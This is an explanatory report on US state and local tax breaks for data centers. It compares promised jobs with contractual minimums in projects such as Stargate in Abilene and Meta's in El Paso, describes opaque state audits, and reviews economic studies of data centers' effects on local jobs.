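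A month later, legislators passed a second bill without a public hearing. It required a company to create either 35 jobs or three for every 20,000 square feet of server space, whichever was fewer. A data center with 100,000 square feet of servers now needed only 15 workers, and only those with more than about 233,000 square feet needed 35. Security and maintenance contractors counted toward the total. A landlord and a tenant could both count the same jobs to qualify for the exemption.

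Legislators later changed their test of success, deciding to continue the exemption as long as data centers added any revenue to rural property tax rolls. In 2022 they also lowered the wage requirement for new projects to 125 percent of average income. A company could therefore comply with the law while delivering much less than supporters had promised in 2010.

Washington's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Committee published the state's first review of the program, *Data Center Equipment*, in 2016. The committee recommended keeping the exemption because it was raising rural property values, but said it was "too early to tell" whether companies would meet their job requirements. They had six years to do so, and the recipients at that time could have complied by hiring as few as 260 people in total. The committee's staff later canceled a second review.

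ProPublica reported a cost of about $205,000 per job from that first review. That figure matches one year's forgone tax divided by the 260 required jobs, while the urban program's $800,000 covers three or four years. The two programs therefore cost about the same per job per year.

| | Tax forgone | Jobs | Cost per job per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural program, at the minimum | $53.3 million a year | 260 required | $205,000 |
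| Microsoft's Washington data centers | $68.4 million in 2023 | 417 employed | $164,000 |
| Urban program | $42.4 million, 2023–26 | 53 reported | $200,000–$267,000 |

Microsoft received more than 65 percent of the savings between 2018 and 2023. Its figure may make the exemption look more effective than it was, because the 417 employees are everyone who worked for Microsoft at its data centers in the state, including any who would have worked there without the exemption.

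The property tax promise has held up much better. In Quincy, a farming town at the center of the industry, data centers reportedly pay about 75 percent of the city's property tax. MRSC, a nonprofit that advises local governments, reports in *What the Data Center Boom Means for Washington Local Governments* that the rate fell from $3.12 per $1,000 of value in 2006 to 88 cents in 2025. At those rates, the tax on a $400,000 house would fall from about $1,250 to about $350. The town has also built a new high school, library and police station. A state working group credited data centers with about 900 direct jobs in Quincy, a lot for a small town (Washington State Department of Revenue, 2025).

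It is less clear how much of this Quincy owes to the tax break. Central Washington has cheap hydroelectric power, which would have attracted data centers anyway. But Microsoft moved some of its servers out of the state in 2009, citing local tax laws, and several companies built or expanded in Oregon while Washington's exemption was lapsed in 2011 and 2012.

### Audits the public cannot read

To check a company's promise, a citizen needs to know which companies received the tax break, what it cost and how many jobs each company created. States often withhold at least one of these facts, and Good Jobs First counts a dozen that do not publish even the total cost.

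Washington State publishes how much each company saved in taxes but has kept the number of jobs at each data center secret. Its 2022 disclosure report attributed 108,320 jobs to the 22 companies that used its data center tax exemption. ProPublica and The Seattle Times found that the Department of Revenue had counted each company's entire workforce in the state, including all 70,379 of Microsoft's employees there. The department said it had reviewed hiring by 26 recipients, but it would not name them or reveal whether any had fallen short of their hiring requirements. The state could reclaim the tax breaks from companies that fell short, but the public could not tell whether it had ever done so.

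A state senator on the committee that oversees tax bills asked the department for the job numbers at each site, and the department refused. The law allows the governor and two committee chairs to see the numbers in confidence. Of the six people who had chaired those committees since 2017, three told the reporters they had never looked at them, and the others did not answer or could not remember.

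Nevada publishes more than Washington but lets companies control access to their audits. The Nevada Independent's *Nevadans get few details into data centers receiving tax breaks* describes a tax agreement that lets a company decide whether the public may read its audit, as long as the company complies with the agreement's terms. State law makes completed audits public once any appeals are over, except for trade secrets and other proprietary information. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union of Nevada said the agreement "seems to flip the statute itself on its head". The Governor's Office of Economic Development, which approves the deals, says it is following legal advice.

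When the Independent requested the completed audits, the office replied that it could release only those of companies that had failed. The public therefore cannot check the evidence that the other companies passed.

The office publishes jobs, wages and investment for each company every two years, which is more than many states do. But these reports lag badly, and the latest includes audit results only for tax breaks approved in 2015 and 2016. For ten years, the office also wrote in the reports that the first audit took place after two years. Officials now say it takes place after five, and the office called the earlier statement a mistake in wording. But a January 2021 report lists a completed audit, with no jobs created, for a data center approved in May 2016, less than five years earlier. For Switch, a large data center operator, the published results combine several tax breaks, so they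 don't show which jobs belong to the data center program.

Nevada officials approved a projected $457 million in tax breaks in exchange for promises of about 300 permanent jobs, $1 billion in new tax revenue and $6.6 billion in economic activity. That is about $1.5 million per promised job, so the case for the program rested almost entirely on the revenue and economic activity. The state tracks the cost of the tax breaks but neither of those benefits. The Independent calculated from state controllers' reports that local governments alone gave up $537 million in sales and use taxes between fiscal years 2017 and 2025.

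States can be more open. Illinois publishes the number of jobs at each subsidized data center every year. Nevada itself audited Tesla, which received a separate tax break, every quarter at first and now audits it every year.

### Repeal, narrower terms and expiry dates

Washington's legislature narrowed the state's tax exemptions for data centers from July 1, 2026. The Washington State Department of Revenue's *Summary of 2026 Legislation* (2026) explains that companies can still buy the first set of servers for a new data center tax-free, but must pay tax on replacements. The law also ended the exemption for refurbishing older data centers. The state expected to collect an extra $63 million in the first year, and the Washington Office of Financial Management's *Notice of House Passage for Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6231* projects $706 million over ten years.

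In December 2026 Governor Bob Ferguson proposed ending the rest of the exemption, which would raise more than $25 million a year. *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Ferguson's office valued the tax on replacement servers at $60 million a year. By those figures, the earlier law had removed roughly 70 percent of the exemption's value.

Ferguson's plan needs the legislature's approval. It would also ban public agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers and make operators publish their water and energy use. On December 2, lawmakers heard the findings on the urban exemption, according to Focal News' *Washington Data Center Tax Break Delivered 53 Jobs for $42 Million* (2026).

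In Texas, Senator Joan Huffman, who chairs the Finance Committee and voted for the exemption in 2013, has filed a bill to repeal it (Marley, *Texas State Senator Joan Huffman files legislation*, November 9, 2026). The legislature, which meets in January 2027, could instead remove electricity from the exemption, raise the job requirement or order stricter audits. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told the July hearing that a full repeal could end Texas's rise as a data center market. Shannon Halbrook of Every Texan, an advocacy group, replied that the industry "no longer needs the subsidy".

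Two other states chose different remedies. Maine's repeal applies only to data centers that begin operating on or after August 1, 2026, including expansions, according to ION Analytics' *DWM Data Center Legislative Tracker* (2026). Virginia kept its exemption but added a tax of 1.1 cents on each kilowatt-hour data centers use, according to The National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). At that rate, a data center drawing a steady 100 megawatts would pay about $9.6 million a year.

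A tax break with an expiry date ends unless legislators vote to keep it, which forces them to reconsider it. Under current law, Washington will issue no new urban certificates after June 2028. But legislators can also postpone an expiry date, as Washington's did in 2022 when they extended the rural program to 2048.

Concern about cost seems to have come first, and the audits then gave legislators another reason to act. Washington legislators passed their restrictions before the July review appeared. In Texas, Huffman called the cost "unsustainable" in an April interview with The Texas Tribune (2026), more than three months before the hearing.

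Companies object most strongly when a state changes the terms of an existing tax break. Opponents of Washington's bill said that companies had relied on their certificates and that canceling them would breach a contract, according to the Washington House Finance Committee's *House Bill Report ESSB 6231* (2026). The rural certificates were supposed to last until 2048. Texas senators also discussed whether to honor existing exemptions. This alarmed Warner and Thornton, whose firm has set up a trade association for the industry there. They note that Texas has historically treated such incentives as commitments.

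The companies have a reasonable point, particularly those that have already hired the workers and spent the money. A state should be reluctant to break its promises if it wants firms to keep theirs. It is less clear what Texas owes the 118 data centers it has not yet audited. Their owners may have invested in good faith, but the comptroller has not yet verified that they kept their promises.

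## Records of individual projects

State auditors check whether a company met its contractual minimum. The records of a single project can also include what companies and officials said before anyone signed, so they can show how much of an announcement ended up in the contract.

| Project | Permanent jobs expected | Permanent jobs required | Required as share of expected | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
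| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | About 1,000 | 357 | 36% | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026 |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | About 1,500 | 775 | 52% | Under construction, with permanent hiring due in 2027 |
| Meta, El Paso, Texas | Up to 300 | 50 | 17% | Planned investment up from $1.5 billion to over $10 billion |
| Meta's Hyperion, Louisiana | At least 500 | 50 | 10% | Planned cost up from $10 billion to about $27 billion |

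In each case the expected number is two to ten times what the company is required to deliver. Planned investment, by contrast, has risen, and at both Meta sites it is now far above the amount first announced.

These projects are well documented because they are enormous, and often because residents objected to them, so they are a poor sample. Four cases are also too few to show how often companies fall short. The Texas audits, which found that six of 20 data centers had broken their terms, are a better guide.

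### How many jobs in Abilene?

Stargate is a program to build AI data centers across the United States for OpenAI. Its main partners are Oracle, a cloud computing company, and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The first campus is in Abilene, a West Texas city of about 126,000 people. Lancium owns the campus, Crusoe constructs the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The companies, local officials and the White House have together given at least eight job figures.

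| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 2021 | Permanent jobs in Lancium's original plan, later a contractual minimum |
| 100 | By January 2025 | Permanent jobs expected from the first phase |
| Over 100,000 | January 2025 | Jobs across the whole Stargate program |
| 400 | 2025 | Permanent jobs expected in eight buildings, at 50 each |
| 357 | After the 2025 expansion | Contractual minimum in the property-tax abatement |
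| Nearly 1,700 | September 2025 | Permanent jobs at the campus and a nearby expansion |
| Up to 9,000 | June 2026 | Construction workers on site |
| About 1,000 | August 2026 | Permanent jobs expected once the campus is complete |

The figure of 57 full-time jobs predates both Stargate and ChatGPT. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021) described a $2.4 billion campus for "Bitcoin mining and other energy-intensive applications". Lancium and its customers planned to spend the money over 20 years and create the 57 jobs.

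Three years later, in the week of the White House announcement, Bloomberg News found the same number in city documents. The project had to create at least 57 full-time positions with an average wage of $57,600. Bloomberg noted that the final number could be higher, that the city's development agency expected 100 jobs from the first phase alone, and that Crusoe expected more than 100. Other outlets were less careful. In the headline of *OpenAI's $100 Billion Stargate Data Center in Texas*, Gizmodo wrote that the site would "Only Employ 57 People", although the article's first sentence included "at least".

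The figure of 57 began as the job forecast for a much smaller project and later became a contractual minimum. Critics who cite it as the number of people working in Abilene are mistaken. It was still reasonable to quote in January 2025, because it showed how few jobs the companies then had to provide under their agreement with the city.

In March 2025 the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) announced that the city and county had approved an expansion to as many as eight buildings, with "hundreds" of jobs. Its later entry for a state economic development award, *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), described growth from two buildings, 100 jobs and $3.4 billion to eight buildings, 400 jobs and more than $47 billion. The agency called the smaller figures the original announcement, but the 2021 plan had been even smaller.

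The city and county amended their tax abatements to match the expansion, and now require 357 jobs. The parties probably reached that number by adding 50 jobs for each of the six extra buildings to the earlier requirement of 57. The new requirement is fairly strict compared with the agency's forecast of 400 jobs, but the gap between it and Oracle's figures is larger.

Oracle's fact sheet on Stargate (2025) gave a figure of nearly 1,700 permanent jobs, which covered both "the campus and nearby expansion." That expansion, of about 600 megawatts, was only a possibility at the time. By April 2026, OpenAI had dropped its plans to expand there, and Microsoft had partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900-megawatt site, according to *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the program's US sites by the research group Epoch AI. Oracle's more recent figure for Abilene is 1,000.

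The two Oracle figures are consistent. If jobs rise in proportion to power, the 1.2-gigawatt campus would account for about 1,130 of the 1,700 jobs with a 600-megawatt expansion, or about 970 with a 900-megawatt one. Oracle therefore doesn't seem to have cut its forecast for the existing buildings, but Abilene now depends on Microsoft for the rest of the 1,700 jobs.

It is harder to establish how many permanent staff work there today. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026), a March post by an Oracle executive, described the site as already operational and praised its first class of trainees, but its only Abilene job figure was for construction workers. In August, Oracle still described the 1,000 as a forecast.

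There is some reason to doubt Oracle's job figure for the campus. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft employed 325 people across all its Texas data centers in 2024 and expected to have 791 employees and contractors there by the end of 2026. Oracle would need more people than that on one campus. But few campuses are this large, and Oracle says its AI data centers typically have more than 1,000 workers per site.

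Whether the project creates 357 or 1,000 permanent jobs also affects how much weight the temporary jobs deserve. Souders (2026), in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, put construction at nearly 20 million hours by June 2026, or about 10,000 years of full-time work. Over the 20 years of the tax abatement, 1,000 permanent jobs would provide 20,000 years of work, while 357 would provide about 7,100, less than the builders had already done.

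### The 100,000 jobs

President Trump's figure of "over 100,000" jobs and OpenAI's of "hundreds of thousands" were for the whole program. OpenAI's blog post called them American jobs without saying what kind. Within days, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI meant construction jobs, and listed electricians, carpenters, laborers and truck drivers.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Oracle agreed to add 4.5 gigawatts to the program and expected the expansion to create more than 100,000 jobs, according to Built In's *OpenAI, Oracle Add 4.5 GW to Stargate AI Data Center Buildout*. The figure was similar to January's, but this time it included manufacturing, local services and the permanent staff. It is unclear whether these jobs were additional to the ones announced in January.

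Oracle's own site-by-site figures are much smaller. Pitcock expected nearly 8,000 permanent jobs across Michigan, New Mexico, Texas and Wisconsin, about 8 percent of 100,000. The same post listed about 4,000 construction jobs each in New Mexico and Wisconsin, 5,000 in Shackelford County, Texas, up to 3,000 in Michigan and more than 8,000 in Abilene. That makes about 24,000 construction jobs, or 32,000 jobs including the permanent staff. The total excludes two SoftBank sites and all suppliers, but these five campuses make up most of Stargate.

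In a November 2024 policy proposal, OpenAI estimated that a 5-gigawatt campus would create or support more than 44,000 jobs in Texas, 14,000 of them in construction. Epoch AI puts the capacity of the seven US sites at just over 9 gigawatts. At OpenAI's ratios, they would bring about 25,000 construction jobs, close to Oracle's total, and about 80,000 jobs overall. To reach "hundreds of thousands" of construction jobs, one would have to count everyone who ever works on a site, however briefly, or include a lot of work done elsewhere.

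Trump also said the 100,000 jobs would come "almost immediately". In mid-2026, a year and a half later, there were up to 9,000 builders in Abilene and 2,700 in New Mexico. Even if every other Oracle site had been at its expected peak, the total would have been closer to 24,000.

The investment promise has fared better. OpenAI said it intended to spend $500 billion over four years, and by April 2026 all seven Stargate sites showed active development. Epoch AI concluded that there was enough time to finish by 2029, but five of the seven sites are not due until the last quarter of 2028. Completing Abilene would give Stargate about 13 percent of its planned capacity nearly halfway through the four years. Large campuses tend to open late in such a schedule, so the low share is not a sign of failure, but there is little room for delay.

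### Buildings, taxes and rents

The companies have built the Abilene campus quickly. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which combines satellite images with company statements and regulatory filings, estimates that the first building was running by late September 2025 and the second by December. Oracle said on September 10, 2026 that six of the eight buildings, with three-quarters of the capacity, had been handed to the customer. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November 1, though Oracle has given no date for them.

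Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that the city's agreements with Lancium and Crusoe required construction to finish by August 2026. The agreements predate the approval of the six extra buildings, so it seems more likely that the deadline covered only the first two, in which case the companies beat it by about eight months. If it covered all eight, they probably missed it by a few months. Oracle missed its own target of mid-2026 for the whole campus.

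Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $31.2 billion. That is two-thirds of the $47 billion the development agency forecast, but 13 times what Lancium announced in 2021. The number of construction workers on site peaked at up to 9,000, compared with the peak of nearly 5,000 that the agency expected in 2025.

Most of the tax revenue is still to come. The Development Corporation of Abilene forecast that the eight buildings would bring the city $22.6 million a year in property tax for 20 years, equal to 32 percent of its property tax budget at the time, and Taylor County $18 million, equal to 25 percent. These forecasts assume a finished campus, so they cannot be checked against a full year of receipts before 2027. The Perryman Group's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025) projected a further $27.2 million in city sales tax from construction, and nearly $9.1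 million for the Development Corporation, which therefore had a financial interest in the project it was promoting.

Much will depend on how appraisers value the equipment. In 2025 a presentation to the local school district, Abilene ISD, listed 959,214 square feet of data center space, roughly the first two buildings, at $184.8 million. The space was 41 percent complete and would be worth about $451 million when finished. Epoch AI estimates that two buildings with their chips cost $7.8 billion, so the shells are about 6 percent of that. Nearly all the rest is equipment, whose total value will fall quickly unless Oracle keeps replacing it.

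Companies can also dispute the valuation. Que Onda Magazine's *Oracle Seeks Lower Tax Bill on Massive Texas Data Center* reports that Oracle protested a $200 million valuation of the first phase, even though it already had an abatement. Property owners in Texas routinely file such protests, and $200 million was small compared with the eventual cost. Still, the accuracy of a tax revenue forecast depends on the valuation after any appeal.

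Residents have faced higher housing costs before any tax relief. *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, KUT News, 2026) reported in August that the average rent in Abilene on the property site Zillow was almost $2,600 a month, up nearly 50 percent in a year and higher than in Austin. Abilene Christian University said in June that more than 100 incoming students had nowhere to live, and it planned to reopen an old residence hall. A case manager at a homeless shelter said that finding a family a home used to take just over a month and could now take six.

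A rent increase of nearly 50 percent, to $2,600 a month, adds about $870 a month, or $10,400 a year. If 2,200 households paid that much more, their extra rent would equal the $22.6 million a year that the city expects in property tax. Zillow's average probably overstates what most tenants pay, because it reflects homes on the market, not existing leases. Some of the extra rent goes to local landlords. But other people gain more from a larger city budget than the tenants who pay the extra rent.

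The campus is probably not the only cause. Abilene already had a housing shortage, with three universities and a large Air Force base, and the shelter's case manager was not sure the data center was to blame. Rents may fall when the builders leave. Still, the timing suggests that the campus contributed, and almost twice as many builders came as the development agency had expected.

Local businesses gave mixed accounts. A brewery employee told KUT about new customers from the site, while staff at a theater, a coffee shop and a delicatessen had noticed no difference. In Oracle's *‘Mid-Sized and Mighty’* (2026), an interview on the company's website, the head of the development agency described full hotels and a taxi owner who had rented six more cars. Full hotels bring in tax, but they are also a sign of a housing shortage.

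### Stricter and looser contracts elsewhere

Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows that a local government can secure more. The county supported it with industrial revenue bonds, which typically replace property tax with negotiated payments. According to Pitcock's *Project Jupiter* (2026), the agreements require 775 permanent jobs, and Oracle expects about 1,500. The company reports its progress to the county each year. In July 2026 the project had 2,700 construction workers, about a quarter of them from New Mexico, and no permanent staff, whom the company plans to start hiring in 2027.

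The county was less demanding about money. Oracle's fact sheet lists $360 million in payments in lieu of taxes, about 0.2 percent of the maximum private investment of $165 billion over the project's life. Oracle's forecasts assume that the project gets its air permit and gas pipeline as planned.

Louisiana's terms for Hyperion, Meta's largest data center project, are closer to El Paso's. The state's development agency announced the project in December 2024 as a $10 billion investment with at least 500 permanent jobs. The sales-tax exemption that legislators had passed earlier that year requires a $200 million investment and 50 jobs, so Meta could deliver a tenth of the jobs and a fiftieth of the investment and still qualify. Investment was never likely to fall that low, and in October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl put the cost of developing the campus at about $27 billion.

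In 2015 Michigan exempted data centers from sales and use tax to attract Switch, an operator that also has a tax agreement in Nevada. The exemption required 1,000 jobs by 2026. Saline Township, also in Michigan, has a Stargate campus under construction and granted a smaller abatement than the developer had requested. If the developer finishes the campus, it will have shown that it did not need the larger abatement.

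The United Kingdom asked for less than any of these. In July 2025 its government signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on possible investment in British data centers, and that September the company announced a project called Stargate UK. The memorandum is not legally binding, so OpenAI would not breach a contract by building nothing.

### Fifty-three agreements in Texas

A broader survey avoids some of the problems of picking famous cases. In *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, Cobler and Keemahill (2026) of The Texas Tribune identified 53 local tax agreements covering 34 data centers. The agreements guaranteed a total of 465 jobs, or about 14 per data center, and roughly half had no job requirement. At $1 billion, the forgone tax comes to about $2.2 million per guaranteed job.

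One deal accounts for more than half of that money. Planetizen's *Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in taxes to data centers* (2026), a reprint of the Tribune's investigation, reports that lawyers for Wurldwide, LLC, which turned out to be Meta, approached El Paso four years earlier. They said the data center would go elsewhere without a large tax break. The local governments agreed to waive 80 percent of the property tax for 35 years, a waiver then projected to be worth $550 million, and Meta agreed to create and maintain 50 jobs.

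The tax break comes to $11 million per required job. *What does El Paso Get from Meta?* (Tricarico, 2026) gives a range for employment with an upper end of 300 people, which would lower the figure to about $1.8 million per job. Both figures are based on the original $1.5 billion plan. Meta now expects to invest more than $10 billion, which makes the tax break more valuable, while the job requirement is still 50. El Paso agreed to a percentage tax break without knowing how much Meta would invest, and the job requirement is fixed, so the city gives up more per required job as Meta's investment grows.

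The Tribune's total is almost certainly too low. The reporters searched every local tax contract that the Texas comptroller had compiled, but the comptroller does not label data centers, and companies often sign through shell companies. Many local governments also left out the value of their deals, though the state requires them to report it.

The deals in Abilene and El Paso give a sense of how much could be missing. Abilene is abating 85 percent of the tax, and if the $22.6 million a year that it expects is the other 15 percent, it is forgiving about $128 million a year, or $2.6 billion over two decades. El Paso expects $16.7 million a year from Meta. If that is the 20 percent left after an 80 percent abatement, the forgiven tax is about $67 million a year, or $2.3 billion over 35 years. These estimates assume that the tax bills stay level, and the forecasts behind them may use other assumptions.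 Even if the combined total were half as large, the two deals would cost more than twice the $1 billion that the Tribune could document.

The job total may be incomplete too. Abilene's 357 jobs and El Paso's 50 would account for 407 of the 465, leaving 58 for 32 other data centers. Either those contracts require almost no jobs, or the Tribune counted an earlier version of the Abilene agreement.

The job guarantees are low, but the companies have said they expect to create many hundreds more full-time jobs than the agreements require. Some officials said that data centers were among their largest taxpayers even after the discount. Trapnell's *How Data Centers Could Deliver $5 Billion Windfall for Texans by 2028* reports on a study commissioned by a business advocacy group, Texans for Economic Liberty. The study estimated that data centers already operating in Texas would pay $2.3 billion in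 local property tax in 2027, about three-quarters of it to school districts. If that is roughly right, the revenue is a much better argument for these deals than the jobs are, though the estimate does not show that the discounts were necessary to get the revenue.

The discounts are also large compared with the budgets of the cities that grant them. Fort Worth expects to return at least $271 million to Meta over 20 years, and in September 2026 it raised its property tax rate to help close a projected $94 million shortfall. El Paso projects a $33 million deficit in 2028, which is about half the tax forgiven in one year, based on the rough estimate above.

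In June 2026, hundreds of El Paso residents attended a city council meeting on whether to withdraw from the Meta agreement. Many were angry that officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, which kept the negotiations off public agendas. By September, local leaders were discussing a community benefits agreement, and Meta had opened applications for a fund for local organizations. These discussions came four years after the first approach, when the city had already given up most of the tax.

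## Statistical studies of jobs and wages near data centers

A data center's payroll doesn't measure how many net jobs it brought to the county, so economists estimate that number by comparing counties that got data centers with places that did not. Five teams have recently done this for the United States, and they disagree. One found no lasting gain that it could distinguish from zero, while another estimated that employment in a host county rose by about 3.5 percent.

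### Counties that were already growing

Companies choose sites with high-voltage power lines, fiber-optic cable, suitable land and sometimes a large water supply. Counties that have all of these tend to be larger, richer and faster-growing than average. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) examines 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. From 2003 to 2007, before any of these centers opened, private employment in the counties grew by 13.6 percent, compared with 7.8 percent in counties that never got one. Average pay was $748 a week, compared with $576.

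A comparison that ignores this head start overstates the data center's effect. Bahar and Wright estimated that data centers raised private employment by 15 percent when they used a standard method that assumes host counties would otherwise have grown like all the others. The estimate fell to about 4 percent when they compared each host county with others on a similar path, and they have since revised their results again.

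### Finding a fair comparison

The standard method is called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose a county has 10,000 jobs when a data center opens and 11,500 five years later, an increase of 15 percent. Over the same period, employment in similar counties without data centers grows by 12 percent. The estimated effect is the difference of 3 percentage points, or 300 jobs. This estimate is right only if employment in the host county would also have grown by 12 percent without the data center. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. If employment there would have grown by 14 percent anyway, the data center added only 100 jobs.

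Nobody can observe how a county would have fared without its data center, but economists can check whether counties with and without data centers were growing at the same rate beforehand. In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, a preliminary study of Texas, Hicks ran this check industry by industry. It failed for total employment, for construction as a whole and for professional and technical services, so difference-in-differences could not reliably estimate the effect of data centers on any of them. Passing the check is only moderately reassuring, because a company may pick a county that is about to start growing.

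Economists can reduce the problem by choosing the comparison counties more carefully. Bahar and Wright got their 4 percent figure from a *synthetic control*, a method that compares each host county with a weighted mix of other counties whose combined employment followed the same path before the data center opened.

Researchers can also compare places where data centers opened with places where companies announced projects and then canceled them. The two groups should be similar, because companies picked both for their power, land and fiber. Bahar and Wright now rely on 52 canceled projects. However, the reason for a cancellation can bias the comparison. If the grid had no power to spare, other local employers may have struggled too, which would make data centers look more beneficial than they are. If residents of a thriving county blocked the project, data centers would look less beneficial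 than they are.

A *shift-share instrument* uses factors unrelated to a county's economy to predict how much its data center industry will grow. The "share" is each county's exposure to the industry, such as its distance from an old long-distance fiber route. The "shift" is the growth of data centers abroad. When worldwide demand rises, counties near the fiber should get more data centers than counties far from it, whether or not their economies are doing well. Economists multiply the share by the shift to get the predicted growth, then estimate how local employment responds to it.

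The method fails if the share affects jobs other than through data centers. The first version of *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) used distance to fiber and each county's share of the nation's urban college population in 1980. The second is hard to accept, because places with many graduates in 1980 have prospered since for many reasons besides data centers.

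Bahar and Wright had a similar problem with an instrument based on the number of high-voltage substations in each county. When they tested it on industries that data centers should barely affect, they got the implausible result that data centers increased employment in manufacturing and finance, so they kept it only as a rough check. Alvarez and colleagues have since replaced their instrument too. In the revised version of *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, the shares are based on where terrain made long-distance cable routes cheap to build and where data centers can connect to the cable. The new instrument does not systematically predict how counties fared before the modern expansion of data centers, which is a good sign but doesn't rule out every other link between old cable routes and later growth.

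### A hundred or two hundred jobs

Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* summarizes Bahar and Wright's current results, which cover about 1,500 facilities and employment from 2003 to 2024. In the decade after an area gets its first large data center, employment rises by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications. Wages do not change. In a typical host county, the gains are roughly 100 to 200 jobs.

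The percentages are large because few people worked in these industries to begin with. In a county with 200 data-processing workers, a 56 percent increase is only 112 more workers.

These results replace much higher estimates that the same economists made in May 2026. Using synthetic controls and about 770 facilities, they had estimated that data centers raised total private employment by 4 to 5 percent, or about 4,400 jobs in the median host county, and wages by about 3 percent. They then roughly doubled the sample and compared host areas with the sites of canceled projects. The wage gain disappeared, and the Brookings summary no longer gives a figure for total employment.

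The newer figure of 150 jobs seems to cover only the two industries, so it should be compared with the May estimate of about 500 extra jobs in the information sector, which includes both, rather than with the 4,400 figure. The estimates for the two industries barely changed. A follow-up note, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (Bahar and Wright 2026), had put the increases at 64 percent for data processing and 40 percent for telecommunications. After the revision, there is still evidence of extra jobs closely tied to data centers, but no longer of a wider local boom.

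The older figures still circulate. A trade magazine printed them in an extract, Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, and news articles have repeated them. Even in the extract, the two economists called their estimate for the information sector the "least settled" of their findings.

The studies' results also depend on who runs the data center. *Hyperscale* facilities belong to companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which run their own computing there. *Colocation* facilities belong to landlords who rent space to other companies. Data-processing jobs grow around both, but Brookings reports telecommunications gains only around hyperscale sites, which need high-capacity fiber and staff to manage the network. The tenants of a colocation building may have no other presence in the area.

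This pattern is less certain than the overall result. In the May note, Bahar and Wright had found similar telecommunications gains around hyperscale sites (46 percent) and colocation sites (36 percent). They had also found that jobs in "other information services" rose by 49 percent in hyperscale counties, and concluded that internet companies were clustering around the campuses. But in the 11 hyperscale counties whose first data center opened after 2016, the estimate was a 61 percent fall. With so few counties in a group, a handful of unusual ones can reverse the result.

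### Texas: no effect, or one too small to see?

Hicks's preliminary study used state records of when Texas data centers registered for the tax break and followed employment in all 254 counties from 2000 to 2024. The estimate for data processing was 153 extra jobs per data center, but it was so uncertain that the true number could easily be zero. For the information sector as a whole, the estimate was slightly negative. The clearest gain was in nonresidential building, at about 195 jobs per data center.

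Hicks concluded that data centers create no net jobs because losses elsewhere in the information sector cancel out the new positions. Since 2010, data processing has gained 256,000 jobs nationally while wired telecommunications has lost 294,000. Some of the data processing jobs may not be new, because the workers may have been doing similar work for the same company before it moved to a different industry code.

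The 153 jobs, however, fall in the middle of Bahar and Wright's range of 100 to 200. The two studies may be measuring the same small effect, which is easier to detect in a national sample than in one state. In a large county with tens of thousands of information workers, 150 more would be hard to distinguish from the sector's ordinary fluctuations, so the lack of a visible gain there is weak evidence that other jobs disappeared. The rise in telecommunications jobs in the national study is also evidence against the idea that workers are merely moving between the two industries, at least near hyperscale sites.

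Hicks, Boyce and colleagues published a journal version of the Texas research, *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, in November 2026. They found no significant effect on growth in information or professional jobs beyond a brief increase before the data centers began operating. Construction employment grew faster for a short time. In an earlier column, Ball State's Center for Business and Economic Research, which Hicks directs, had said large data centers might be an exception. The journal study found that neither large nor small ones attracted clusters of high-tech employers, probably because AI training can run far from the people who use the results.

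### Larger estimates for whole counties

Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities and rural economies barely feel a dent*, compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. Total employment was about 0.9 percent higher in the first three years and about 3.5 percent higher in the longer term. Wages eventually rose by 5 percent and the number of businesses by 4.7 percent.

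In a county with 100,000 jobs, 3.5 percent is 3,500 jobs. A large data center might employ 200 people. Bahar and Wright cite research on high-tech industries in which each new job supports about 2.5 others nearby. At that rate, the data center's 200 jobs would support about 500 others, for a total of 700, a fifth of the estimated 3,500.

The rest could have ordinary explanations. Construction crews may stay for years as a campus expands, and the first data center often brings others. In Bahar and Wright's May sample, half of the host counties had at least two large data centers, and the average was almost five. Yue and Zeng also found larger gains in counties that attracted several within five years. Their 3.5 percent figure therefore better describes the effect of becoming a data center location than the effect of one building, and a county with a single project should expect a smaller gain.

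The more damaging explanation, raised by Alvarez and colleagues, is that the host counties would have grown faster anyway. Bahar and Wright's withdrawn estimate of 4 to 5 percent gives this objection some weight, because it also came from comparing host counties with places that had never attracted a data center. This doesn't prove Yue and Zeng wrong, but their figure needs to pass a similar test.

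The gains were also uneven. Employment rose by about 4.1 percent in metropolitan counties, while less populous counties saw a negligible effect on jobs and wages and a slight fall in unemployment. *The economic impact of data centers*, Georgia Tech's account of its researchers' work, explains that rural data centers often have fewer than 100 permanent workers and bring in specialized services from elsewhere. This is discouraging for places like Haskell County, but Bahar and Wright's May paper had found a larger effect in rural counties than in urban ones, so it is also unsettled which areas benefit more.

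Alvarez and colleagues studied the longest period, from 1995 to 2020. They measured the size of each county's data center industry by its cumulative revenue, so their results are hard to translate into jobs per building. In the first version, each 2.7-fold increase in revenue raised total employment by about 3.9 percent by 2020, and data-processing employment by 29 percent. Construction gains were largest in 2005 and 2010, and much smaller later.

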